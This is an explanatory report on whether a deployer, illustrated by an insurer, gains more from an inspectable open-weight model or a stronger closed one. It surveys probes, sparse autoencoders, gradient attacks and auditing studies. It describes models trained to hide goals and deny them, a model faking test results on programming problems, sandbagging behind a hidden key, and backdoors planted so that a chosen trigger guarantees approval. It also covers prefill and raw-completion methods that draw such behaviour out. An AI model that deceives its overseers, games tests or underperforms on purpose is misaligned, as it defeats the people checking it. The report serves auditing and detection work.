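# Choosing between a weaker AI model that can be inspected and a stronger closed one

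## Open weights, API access and what a deployer can inspect

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. A company that puts one to use, whoever built it, is called the deployer, and it has two main ways to get a model. It can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights (the numbers that training produced), and run it on its own machines. Or it can send text through an interface (an API) to a closed model, which the developer keeps on private servers and charges for. The strongest models are closed, but an open-weight model lets the deployer look at what happens inside while the model works, and change it. Inspectability is how far the deployer can examine, test and alter a model's internals, as opposed to reading its outputs.

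Suppose an insurer wants a model to read each household claim file (the customer's letter, the repair estimate and the policy) and recommend a payment. A clerk must approve large payments, but small ones go out unreviewed. In a trial on old claims, the closed model makes fewer mistakes than the open-weight one, as expected while open models trail the best closed ones by some months. Some of the insurer's engineers still prefer the open model because they could look inside it. Whether that is useful depends on which of the model's internal numbers they can access and what they can do with them.

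### The numbers inside a model

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its *weights* are numbers, usually billions of them, that are set during training and stay the same for every claim. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes for each text, layer by layer, as it turns the letter into a recommendation. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, produces a list of 4,096 activations for every token at every layer.

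The last step yields *token probabilities*, which are how likely the model is to write each possible token next. If the next word will be "pay" or "refuse", the insurer wants to know whether the split is 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. Asking the model how sure it is isn't a reliable substitute. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing guarantees that the confidence a model writes down matches the probability it computed.

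*Gradients* measure how much an outcome, such as the probability of "pay", would change if each weight or input number changed slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights. A tester can use them to search for the few odd words in a claim letter that turn a refusal into a payment.

### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, borrow the terms black-, grey- and white-box from software testing and add "outside-the-box", their own term for information about how a developer built and tested a model. For the insurer the levels come to this:

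| Access | What the insurer has | What it can do with the claims model |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Run old claims and score the answers; swap a name or postcode and compare; try letters written to fool the model |
| Grey-box | The same, plus some extra signals or controls, such as token probabilities or setting the start of the answer | Send the unsure recommendations to a clerk; make the answer begin in a chosen way |
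| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, with the ability to retrain | Look for warning signs in the activations; search for weaknesses with gradients; alter the model |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, documentation, the developer's own test results | Check whether the trial claims were already in the training data; aim tests at known weak spots |

A deployer can have the other kinds of access without getting outside-the-box information. An open-weight download usually comes without the training data, so the insurer can have all the weights without knowing what data the model was trained on. A closed vendor could provide long test reports without sharing any weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides outside-the-box information into training data, deployment settings, internal test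 results and safety measures, and grades access to each from minimal to comprehensive. For test results, minimal access means the developer only attests to what its tests found, while comprehensive access includes full reports and transcripts.

Writers use "grey-box" for different kinds of access. Casper and colleagues hold that fine-tuning (further training) requires more than grey-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on one's own data, and even a limited view of activations, as grey-box. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use the term for access to the logs, prompts and tool records of a firm that deploys someone else's model. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026) applies it to tests that draw on the client's own users and industry while the model stays a black box.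 Any deployer that keeps records has that much access. A consultant who sells the insurer a "grey-box audit" may therefore be offering no view of the model's weights or activations.

As a middle option, a vendor can run a customer's inspection code on its own servers and return the results, so that the weights never leave. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. Vendors do not normally offer this; Michaelov and colleagues knew of no closed model whose vendor provides internal states.

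### The tools

Four of the common tools need activations.

A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to detect some property from a model's activations. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' politics. If no classifier can predict from the activations whether a user seems conservative or liberal, that is better evidence against such flattery than many neutral-looking answers. The insurer could test for a claimant's ethnic origin in the same way. A probe may fail just because it is a poor probe, though, and success shows only that the activations contain the information, not that it affects the payment.

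A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the activations as a short list of active "features" drawn from a very large dictionary. People can often name a feature ("water damage", "threat to sue"), which helps when nobody knows in advance what to look for. The *logit lens* passes activations from a middle layer directly to the model's final step, to show which word the model would have produced if it had stopped there. *Steering* adds a chosen pattern to the activations during a run to push the model's behaviour in some direction.

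The remaining tools work on the text or on the weights. *Prefilling* means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue. An insurer could begin the answer with "I recommend refusing this claim because" and see what reasons the model gives. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended the technique to customers as a way to enforce a format or skip preambles. *Raw text completion* gives the model a string to continue without any chat format, as Anthropic allowed in an older interface. A tester can then have the model continue any document, including a conversation in which the customer speaks next. *Fine-tuning* is further training on chosen examples. The insurer could use its years of settled claims to teach the model. Fine-tuning is also useful for testing, because a small number of new examples can bring back abilities that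 a developer has trained a model to suppress.

### Three things that "open" bundles together

An engineer who asks for an open model may want to read its internals, control its sampling and training, or keep one version fixed. These are separate needs, and the gap between closed and open-weight models is different for each.

As explained above, the insurer can read a model's internals only if it has the weights. Having the weights also lets it know what it is testing, because it can run the model alone. A closed product may combine the model with a hidden system prompt (standing instructions that the vendor puts before the customer's text), filters and search tools, and Michaelov and colleagues argue that an outsider then cannot tell which part produced a given answer.

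Closed vendors have lately been reducing the degree of control they give deployers. A model samples each token from a set of probabilities, and the temperature setting changes how random the choice is. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and token-probability settings from their requests unless they switch the model's reasoning off, which is possible on the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna but not on GPT-6 Astra. The insurer would therefore face its trade-off even within OpenAI's range, because seeing token probabilities would mean using a weaker model with its reasoning switched off. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells customers to leave out the sampling settings, and a request that prefills the answer returns an error. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's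 developer forum why token probabilities had vanished and was told that this was intended for all 3.X models.

OpenAI is also withdrawing fine-tuning. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting new jobs from its remaining customers. For an insurer choosing now, the strong closed models are close to pure black boxes, and older comparisons that list grey-box features for them are out of date.

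A fixed version matters to an insurer because people dispute claims late. If a customer contests a refusal eighteen months on, the insurer may want to run the same file through the same model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and the August 2025 version of GPT-5 shuts down on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after its date. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) gave two months' notice of Claude Sonnet 4.5's retirement. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the entry for that model on Amazon's cloud service, lists a guaranteed life of one year from launch. OpenAI retires fine-tuned copies along with the model they are based on.

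Dated version names help while they remain available, but the customer has to trust that the model behind the name hasn't changed. Behaviour can shift a good deal between versions. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models can recognise prime numbers, on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. A downloaded model stays the same as long as the insurer keeps the file. Different hardware, or compressing the weights to save memory, can still alter some answers, so the insurer should keep a record of its set-up along with the weights.

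### Where open weights stop short

If the insurer picks the open-weight model but does not want to buy and run the hardware, it can pay a hosting company to run the model. The insurer then gets another API, to which it sends text and from which it receives text. Some hosts also provide token probabilities and control over sampling, but they usually do not give access to activations.

Size is one reason serving software doesn't normally return a model's activations. In *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, Schmitt-Ulms works through the numbers for Qwen3-8B on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. For a text of about 8,000 tokens, activations from just four layers take up 268 megabytes, at 4,096 numbers per token per layer and two bytes per number. That is too much to put in an ordinary reply, and most vLLM users don't need it. So a deployer can choose an open-weight model for its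 inspectability and still see about as little of its workings on live claims as a closed vendor's customer would.

The insurer could still download the same weights, study them on a rented machine for a fortnight before launch, and leave the daily work to the host. It would have to trust that the host runs the same weights at the same precision, and it could not run a probe on live claims. Some shared services do return a model's internals. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes an American service that runs researchers' code on open-weight models it hosts, and *eDIF* (2025) describes a European counterpart. Both exist for research, and an insurer could hardly send its customers' files through them.

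Live monitoring therefore requires the deployer to run the model, on owned or rented machines. Reading activations adds little computation. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that copies activations out while the model runs, slowing batch work by 0.4% to 6.8% and moderate live use by about 6% on average. The engineering is harder. Yu, Xiong and colleagues found that standard serving software exposes only some of the internals, often through features meant for debugging. The vLLM feature that Schmitt-Ulms describes saved activations only for the prompt, which would include the claim file but not the model's answer.

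Open weights also fall short of open source. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) divides a model into weights, code and training data. An open-weight release contains the weights. An open-source release, by the Initiative's definition, adds the training code and either the training data or a detailed account of how the developer built it. The Initiative campaigns for open source, but its example is fair. Researchers put new facts into the training data of Olmo, a fully open model from the institute Ai2, and watched the model memorise and forget them, which nobody can do with weights alone. Pythia and SmolLM are open to a similar degree. If the insurer's trial claims resemble material the model has already seen, the trial score will overstate the model's ability, and the insurer can only settle whether they do by checking the training data.

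### What the insurer wants to catch

Most failures will be ordinary errors, such as a misread estimate or an overlooked excess. A deployer can measure how often these happen by testing the model on old claims with known outcomes, which requires only black-box access. Confident falsehoods are harder for a clerk to spot, because a recommendation that cites a nonexistent policy clause reads just like one that cites a real clause. Token probabilities or a probe might flag some of them, and so might a program that looks up the clause. The model may also be accurate overall and still recommend lower payouts for claimants from certain postcodes. Testers can detect this bias with pairs of claims that differ only in the postcode, if they think to write them.

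A model can also cheat by satisfying a check without doing the work. If instructed to compare each estimate with a price list, it might mark the comparison as done without opening the list. A deployer could detect this from a log of the model's actions, but not from its recommendation. Hidden behaviour appears only under some condition. It may arise by accident, or an attacker may plant it, for instance by slipping examples into the training data so that a claim containing a certain phrase always gets paid. Ordinary test claims will miss it unless one happens to meet the condition, and this is the failure for which people most often want white-box access. Finally, the model may change without notice, in which case all earlier test results describe a model that is no longer in use.

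The possible causes of an AI failure can be hard to tell apart afterwards. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose rented AI assistant begins steering clients toward a fraudulent product. They list five possible causes: poisoned fine-tuning data, a corrupted entry in the document store, instructions hidden in the prompt, a model update, and weak controls on the tool that executes transactions. Three of the five lie largely in the system around the model, so the firm can look for them in its own logs. To test for poisoned data, it would have to ask the vendor. An insurer running its own copy of an open-weight model would have both the logs and the weights, and could rule out an update by checking the model file. It would still lack the original developer's training data.

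## Theoretical arguments for and against looking inside a model

If the insurer takes the open-weight model, it accepts more mistakes in return for access to the weights. That is sensible only if the access can reveal something that tests of the closed model would miss. Casper and colleagues argue in detail that it can. They wrote for external auditors, who examine a developer's model on behalf of a regulator or the public, and some of their arguments are weaker when a company is checking one model for one job.

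### What tests from the outside can establish

A claim letter can take so many forms that testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. Casper and colleagues argue that a finite number of queries therefore guarantees nothing about untested inputs unless the tester makes some further assumption. In practice, testers pick inputs that seem relevant and tend to miss backdoors (planted triggers that change a model's output) and inputs crafted to make the model fail.

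The insurer can add the assumption that next year's claims will resemble last year's. Suppose it draws n old claims at random and the model makes no serious error on any of them. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/n. After 3,000 claims without a serious error, the insurer can be 95% confident that such errors affect fewer than about one claim in 1,000. This reasoning fails for a fraudster, who does not write letters at random, and it is impractical for very rare failures, since ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million claims. The coverage argument is therefore weak for ordinary errors but much stronger for rare or deliberately triggered ones.

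Gradients help with deliberate attacks because they guide the search for a harmful claim letter. The insurer can get part of this benefit while keeping the closed model. Casper and colleagues report that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running gradient searches on an open model and then trying the results on the closed ones. An engineer could do the same with claim letters, although a failed attack would prove little about the closed model's own weak points.

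Casper and colleagues also object, as Michaelov and colleagues do, that an outsider cannot test the parts of a closed product separately. This objection applies fully to the deployer. Black-box access also makes repair harder, because the main remedy is to train on the examples that went wrong, which may leave the cause in place. A customer whose vendor has withdrawn fine-tuning cannot do that either, though it can still rewrite its prompt or add its own checks.

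Their remaining objection is that a model's outputs can mislead people about its reasons. A model may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the test can correct only the tested answers. A language model's explanation of a decision also tends not to match how it reached the decision. This matters to the insurer as much as to any auditor, because the insurer has to tell customers why it refused their claims. Black-box tests can still provide evidence about causes. The paired claims described earlier can show that a postcode changed the payment, though it is risky to generalise from a few such pairs to all claims.

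Other arguments in the paper concern only auditors. Developers have reasons to restrict outsiders' access, weak audits can create unwarranted public trust in a model, and today's black-box audits may become the legal norm. A regulator might demand more access on these grounds, but they give an insurer no reason to accept a weaker model. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, add that a general-purpose model behaves differently in different deployments, so evaluators should look for dangerous abilities in its internals. The insurer knows its deployment and can test the claims process it will run.

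Casper and colleagues concede that access is "necessary but not sufficient" for a rigorous audit. They acknowledge that nobody can yet explain in detail how a state-of-the-art model computes its answers, and that researchers often judge interpretability tools by intuition because they lack benchmarks tied to practical tasks.

### Identical answers, one of them a lie

A stronger argument for access holds however many tests a deployer can run. Suppose the insurer asks two models whether they favour any repair firm, and both reply, "No, I have no such preference," but someone has trained one of them to favour a firm and deny it. A text monitor (a language model that reads another model's inputs and outputs and flags problems) receives the same words in both cases, so at any threshold it flags honest and dishonest denials equally often, which is no better than guessing. But the two models have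 different weights, so their activations can differ even when their answers are the same.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) define a *knowing falsehood*, a term they use instead of "deception" because the latter usually implies intent. A model's final response contains a knowing falsehood if it asserts at least one statement that the model believes to be false, given everything that came before the response. In symbols, the response must assert some statement s such that Bel(not-s | C), where C is the preceding context and Bel stands for what this particular model believes. The statement may be true, as long as the model believes it is false.

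Belief is hard to establish in a language model, so Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three grounds for it:

- The context contains clear evidence, such as the result of a tool the model has just used.
- The model gives a different answer once the tester removes some pressure or incentive to lie.
- The model could not have done well on its training data without absorbing the belief.

A knowing falsehood is *contextual* if the evidence is in the context, and *introspective* otherwise. The faked price comparison described earlier is contextual, because the log shows that the model never opened the list. The denial about the repair firm is introspective. To label an introspective falsehood, the tester must know something about the model that is not in the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested such a case, in which two models denied the same hidden goal and only one had it. Their probe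 separated the denials almost perfectly.

The argument has limits for a deployer because it applies only to a single text. A model's preference for one repair firm can do harm only if it affects some of the model's recommendations, so the insurer could look for it by counting which firms each model recommends over a thousand claims. Black-box testing is at a disadvantage only when the behaviour is too rare, or depends on too unusual a condition, to show up in such a count.

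Token probabilities also carry information that the text does not. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried a much simpler method than probing activations. They asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to an admission and a denial. Over their eight models with hidden goals, this did about as well as one of their best probes. The argument therefore supports access to token probabilities almost as strongly as access to activations, though customers of the strongest closed models get neither.

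A lie detector also has nothing to find when the model is sincerely wrong, as it will be in most of the insurer's failures.

A model's "beliefs" can depend on the role it is playing. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so. Their probe caught the denials when the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer, but almost none of them when it described a free user. They suggest that the persona the model adopts with free users may not "believe" it has the goal. An insurer that probes its model before launch could likewise miss a hidden goal if its tests never include the condition that brings it out.

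### Backdoors that the weights do not reveal

Even complete access to a model has a proven limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm plants a backdoor, so that a tiny change to an application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, guarantees approval. The firm then tells applicants what to change, for a fee. The bank's accuracy tests look normal because ordinary applications almost never contain the change.

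Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some training methods, no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from a clean one, even if the bank has all the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows only moderately with the size of the model, which excludes searches that would take impractically long.

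The proof covers two simple methods of training classifiers, neither of which produces a language model, and it shows only that such backdoors can exist. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to backdoor *any* classifier so that testers who can only query it, and who lack the key, cannot feasibly find a single input on which it differs from the original. This broader guarantee does not extend to testers who can read the weights, so inspection keeps an advantage in theory. Still, an inspector who finds nothing has not shown that the model is clean. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that existing detection methods would probably expose attackers who instead slip examples into the training data.

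A deployer can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Training the model a little further is unreliable, because at least one of the backdoors in the paper survives it. Adding random noise to the inputs can work if the deployer knows roughly how large a change the trigger needs. The insurer might instead round every amount to the nearest ten pounds before giving it to the model, which would erase a trigger hidden in the pence but not one hidden in a phrase. Cleaning inputs requires no access to the weights, so a customer of a closed model can do it too.

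### Why a readable signal is not yet an explanation

Even if the insurer's probe can tell from the activations that a claimant comes from a poor district, this would not establish that the model uses that fact. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the problem is general. Researchers have trained accurate probes on deliberately randomised representations. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points produce different sets of features, and random versions have matched trained ones on some standard tests. The paper comes from Guide Labs, which builds an alternative to these tools, but the studies it cites are by other researchers.

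They propose two conditions for a faithful explanation. The first is agreement, meaning that the explanation must predict what happens when someone intervenes. Before it picks a word, a model gives each candidate a score, called a logit. If an explanation attributes two points of the score for "refuse" to the concept of water damage, then removing that concept should lower the score by about two. In general, the predicted change and the observed change must differ by no more than a stated tolerance:

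|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

The other condition, validity, requires that the model's training included that kind of intervention. Otherwise, its response may reflect only how unusual the input is.

How much this matters depends on what the insurer wants the signal for. An alarm only has to go off more often for bad recommendations than for good ones, and the insurer can check that on claims whose outcomes it knows. A reason given to a customer, or a statement that the model ignores ethnic origin, has to hold up when an engineer alters the model's activations and runs the claim again. Open weights make this test possible, and paired letters do not.

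Some leading researchers doubt that methods for looking inside a model will ever justify high confidence. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind helped to found mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what a network computes. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda now considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) rejects his earlier view that only inspection can be trusted because a deceptive model could fake its words but hardly its "thoughts". He argues that people who reason this way hold black-box methods to a strict standard that they forget to apply to interpretability. Interpretability tools miss things, and there is no ground truth to check their results against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy special-case rules alongside their cleaner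 structure. Above all, it is very hard to prove that a model has no mechanism for deception, because one may exist in a part that researchers have not understood.

One reader replied that a researcher who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part. Another answered that existing explanations account for perhaps 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts they address. Nanda added that many pieces that make sense separately might still combine in unexpected ways. A different reader favoured inspection because companies train their products hard to sound friendly, which may make a commercial model's words less trustworthy, relative to its internals, than those of the research models on which black-box methods have done well. Nanda agreed in principle. Another commenter doubted that anyone could convince other people that a model was deceptive without evidence from its behaviour. The insurer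 might have the same trouble in a dispute, where two hundred paired claims would probably persuade more people than a probe's score.

Nanda was writing about AI far more capable than people and had in mind something like a 99.9% chance of preventing catastrophe. An insurer can accept a lower chance than that. He recommends interpretability as one layer among several, since a probe that takes little compute is useful if its mistakes differ from those of the other checks. If a text monitor missed one bad recommendation in five and a probe missed half, the pair would miss one in ten, as long as the misses were independent.

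### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would object to both of the insurer's options. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that important decisions need models that people can understand directly, such as a short list of rules or a scorecard. Rudin reasons that an explanation added afterwards must be wrong somewhere, because one that always matched the model could replace it. She also calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, three rules based on age, sex and past offences did about as well. She suggests a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs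 equally well.

Later work supports the claim about accuracy for data in tables. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of model on 23 facts about borrowers' credit histories. Accuracy in predicting default ranged from 69.7% to 73.8%, and an interpretable model scored highest. An eight-layer neural network reached 72.2%, and a decision tree with seven endpoints reached about 72%.

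When data are noisy, a simple model can predict about as well as a complex one. Two borrowers with the same record may fare differently because one of them falls ill, and no model can predict that from the record. A complex model tends to fit such accidents in its training data and then do worse on new cases, so the analyst has to restrict its complexity. Many models, including some simple ones, then perform about equally well. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were slightly more accurate, and a public policy study that found no direct trade-off.

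Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, separates noisy problems from those in which the input determines the answer, such as whether a photograph shows a chair. She puts language in the second group, where very complex networks dominate, so a scorecard is not an option for a task such as reading a customer's letter.

Rudin's argument also requires more than open weights provide. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to comprehend *or* if its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS was a black box only because it was secret, and its documentation suggests that it would have been interpretable if published. A closed language model is both secret and too complicated. If the insurer downloads an open-weight model instead, it gets billions of numbers that it can inspect but not understand in Rudin's sense. It would be giving up accuracy for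 partial inspectability, whereas in Rudin's best cases a model can be fully interpretable with almost no loss of accuracy. Rudin says in an AIhub interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), that "we currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable".

Some developers are trying to build interpretability into the model. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) surveys these designs, and Madsen and colleagues have trained one, Steerling-8B. It calculates the score for each word as a sum of contributions from labelled concepts, plus a remainder that it reports separately. Its average benchmark results are within about 10% of those of open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Madsen and colleagues found that the penalty from the design stayed small and did not grow with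 scale. They do not claim that people can understand the whole model, however. An ordinary network still calculates how active each concept is, and a concept labelled "water damage" might also carry information about the claimant's postcode. Steerling-8B is also small, at eight billion parameters.

The insurer could apply Rudin's argument to only part of the job. In *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning* (Balek, Sýkora and colleagues, 2024), language models turned texts into a few readable features, and a separate program learned explicit rules from them. On five datasets, including one from banking, these features predicted about as well as the far more numerous and unreadable ones from SciBERT, an older language model. A closed model could similarly extract the cause of damage, the repair cost and the relevant policy clause from each file, and a published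 set of rules could then calculate the payment. The insurer still could not see how the model read the file, but a clerk could check each extracted fact against it, and the insurer could explain the calculation exactly. Balek and colleagues did not test whether such rules match a current model that makes the whole decision, so the insurer would have to run that comparison on its own claims.

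## Experiments on finding hidden behaviour before deployment

To test whether inspection finds more than questioning does, researchers need to know the right answer in advance, so they train a hidden tendency, or *planted behaviour*, into a model. They then give the model to auditors who do not know what the tendency is and count how often the auditors find it. If some auditors can only chat with the model while others also have its weights, the difference in their success rates measures what the extra access adds. For the insurer, the equivalent task would be to discover a claims model's hidden tendency to favour one repair firm in the few weeks before launch.

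Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind with human auditors, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model exploited flaws in the system that scored its answers during training and concealed this aim. Three of the four teams of auditors found the aim, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note in *AuditBench* (2026). Four teams are too few to tell whether a team succeeded because of its access or its members' skill, and auditors cannot repeat the test once they know the answer.

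### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues avoided both problems by using an AI agent as the auditor, since an agent can start afresh any number of times. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The behaviours included always flattering the user, inventing citations when asked for sources on AI safety, and leaning towards Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into some copies with example conversations that display it, and into others with documents that describe it. They then trained every copy, at one of two strengths, not to confess its behaviour when asked, which made 56 models in total.

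The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target and write the target's system prompt, much as a customer of most APIs can, and it had at most one other tool in each set of runs. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each target with each tool, or 896 audits per tool.

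| What the auditor had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain chat | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a prompt generator | 58.0% |
| Sampling the user's turn, with a prompt generator | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a prompt generator | 51.6% |
| Any of those three without the generator | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, a program that puts models through staged scenarios | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

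*Sampling the user's turn* means having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to hide information when it writes as the assistant may reveal it when it writes as the user. The prompt generator is a second model that writes 20 or 100 varied openings, runs them all and returns the results to the auditor.

Of the tools in the table, only steering requires access to activations. Sheshadri and colleagues tested five such white-box tools: two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, and "activation oracles", which are models that describe another model's activations in words. On target models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the five tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made little difference on models that had learned it from conversations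 and had the same weaker training. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered the success rate by between 3 and 4 percentage points.

The best black-box result also depends heavily on how the behaviour was planted. With raw text completion, the auditor succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. The overall rate was 58.0% and the four groups are equal in size, so the rate on the models trained on conversations must have averaged only about 31%. Nearly all of the tool's gain therefore came from the models trained on documents. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that raw completion matches the format of those training documents. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own habit may well reproduce part of one when asked to continue an arbitrary document. If the insurer's model had picked up a preference for a repair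 firm from ordinary training data, there would probably be no such documents to reproduce.

The hardest group was the models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On these models, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve tools did worse.

Two features of the design limit what a deployer can conclude from the ranking. First, the sparse autoencoders, logit lens and activation oracles were run on 50 fixed, general questions, whereas the prompt generator could write new openings to test the auditor's hypotheses. The experiment therefore compares particular tools, and better-built white-box tools might have done better. Second, all 56 models had a hidden behaviour. An auditor required to make ten guesses would also make ten about a model with no hidden behaviour, and AuditBench does not measure how often those guesses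 would lead someone to reject it.

### From evidence to a correct guess

A tool could bring up strong evidence without helping the auditor, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed an active feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was very close to the truth, but the auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

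The auditor often did not use the tool it was given. When it had raw text completion without the generator, it never called the tool in two thirds of the runs. Other tools distracted it. Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they did not have, and the auditor spent its time on those. After reading Petri's reports, it asked the target model about a third as many questions as it did in plain chat, and in half of these runs it used the questions to test ideas taken from Petri. With the reports, it noticed a model that gives in to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with plain chat, but it noticed one that withholds information to protect animals in only 37 runs, down from 60.

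Tools helped most when they suggested a subject the auditor would not have thought of. One group of models was sceptical about regulating AI, but only in discussions of specific laws. On one such model, the auditor identified this in one of 16 runs with plain chat. Sparse autoencoder features about governance and regulation raised that to eight, activation oracles to 14, and prefilling or raw completion with the generator to 15. Another model praised the work of anyone who claimed to be from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped with that model, but when the auditor had it write users' messages, it invented users from Anthropic, and the auditor found the favouritism in 14 of 16 runs.

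Checking a suspicion is easier than coming up with the right one, so the insurer has an advantage over AuditBench's agent. It already has a list of things it fears, such as postcode bias or a favoured repairer, and can test for each directly. A more capable auditor might also make better use of the same evidence, as Sheshadri and colleagues expect. Some behaviours would still be hard to catch. In Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), a set of standard black-box tests detected a model's hidden loyalty to a politician 0% of the time when the auditors didn't know whom it favoured, and seldom when they did.

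### The techniques that closed vendors restrict

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared a similar range of tools on simpler secrets. They trained some models to give hints about a secret word without writing it, some to follow a coded instruction without revealing its content, and others to answer as if they knew the user's gender while denying that they knew it. A smaller model, acting as the auditor, had to guess the secret from a single exchange and the output of one tool.

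Prefilling and sampling the user's turn revealed the secret more than 90% of the time when it was the coded instruction or the user's gender. In those two settings, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders did better than the transcript alone but stayed well below 90%. No method did well on the secret word when the auditor asked for it outright, although asking in another language, with a prefill, helped. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the internals often held nothing useful because a model can refuse to answer "What is your secret?" without retrieving the secret, so its activations don't contain it. When they gave the models ordinary tasks that drew on the secret, the white-box tools helped the auditor considerably. The insurer should therefore read activations while its model is deciding real claims, since they may reveal little when someone questions it.

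Cywiński et al. and Sheshadri et al. both class prefilling, raw completion and sampling the user's turn as black-box techniques, because the tester sees only text. But all three require control over the exact text that enters the model, including the hidden markers that separate speakers. Anyone running downloaded weights has that control, but customers of closed models mostly don't. Claude Fable 5.2 rejects prefills, Anthropic's raw completion belonged to an older interface, and OpenAI is withdrawing fine-tuning. Cywiński et al. call sampling the user's turn "non-standard" for an API. Any customer can still vary the prompts, the system prompt and the worked examples.

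In these experiments, open weights helped mainly by letting the auditor control the model's input, and much less by letting it read activations. This makes auditing easier for a deployer, because the three best tools in AuditBench don't require probes, interpretability skills or stored activations. An insurer that rents an open-weight model from a hosting company could also use these tools if the host accepts unformatted text.

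However, the closed model's disadvantage may be smaller than it appears from the table of success rates. Without the prompt generator, the three special techniques did no better than plain chat. AuditBench has no run that combines the generator with plain chat, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the special formats and how much from trying a hundred varied openings. Petri comes closest to that combination. Its reports did not raise the overall success rate, but its standard scenarios mostly test for high-stakes sabotage. The insurer could try varied openings on a closed model too, by having another model write hundreds of unusual claim letters and sending them through the API.

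### Retraining as a test

Fine-tuning can also reveal what a model is hiding. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested this with partners in a contest about *sandbagging*, which is when a model conceals how capable it is. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, did worse than they could on certain tests unless the prompt contained a hidden key. The other three did not sandbag, though two had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. A blue team had to decide which models were sandbagging.

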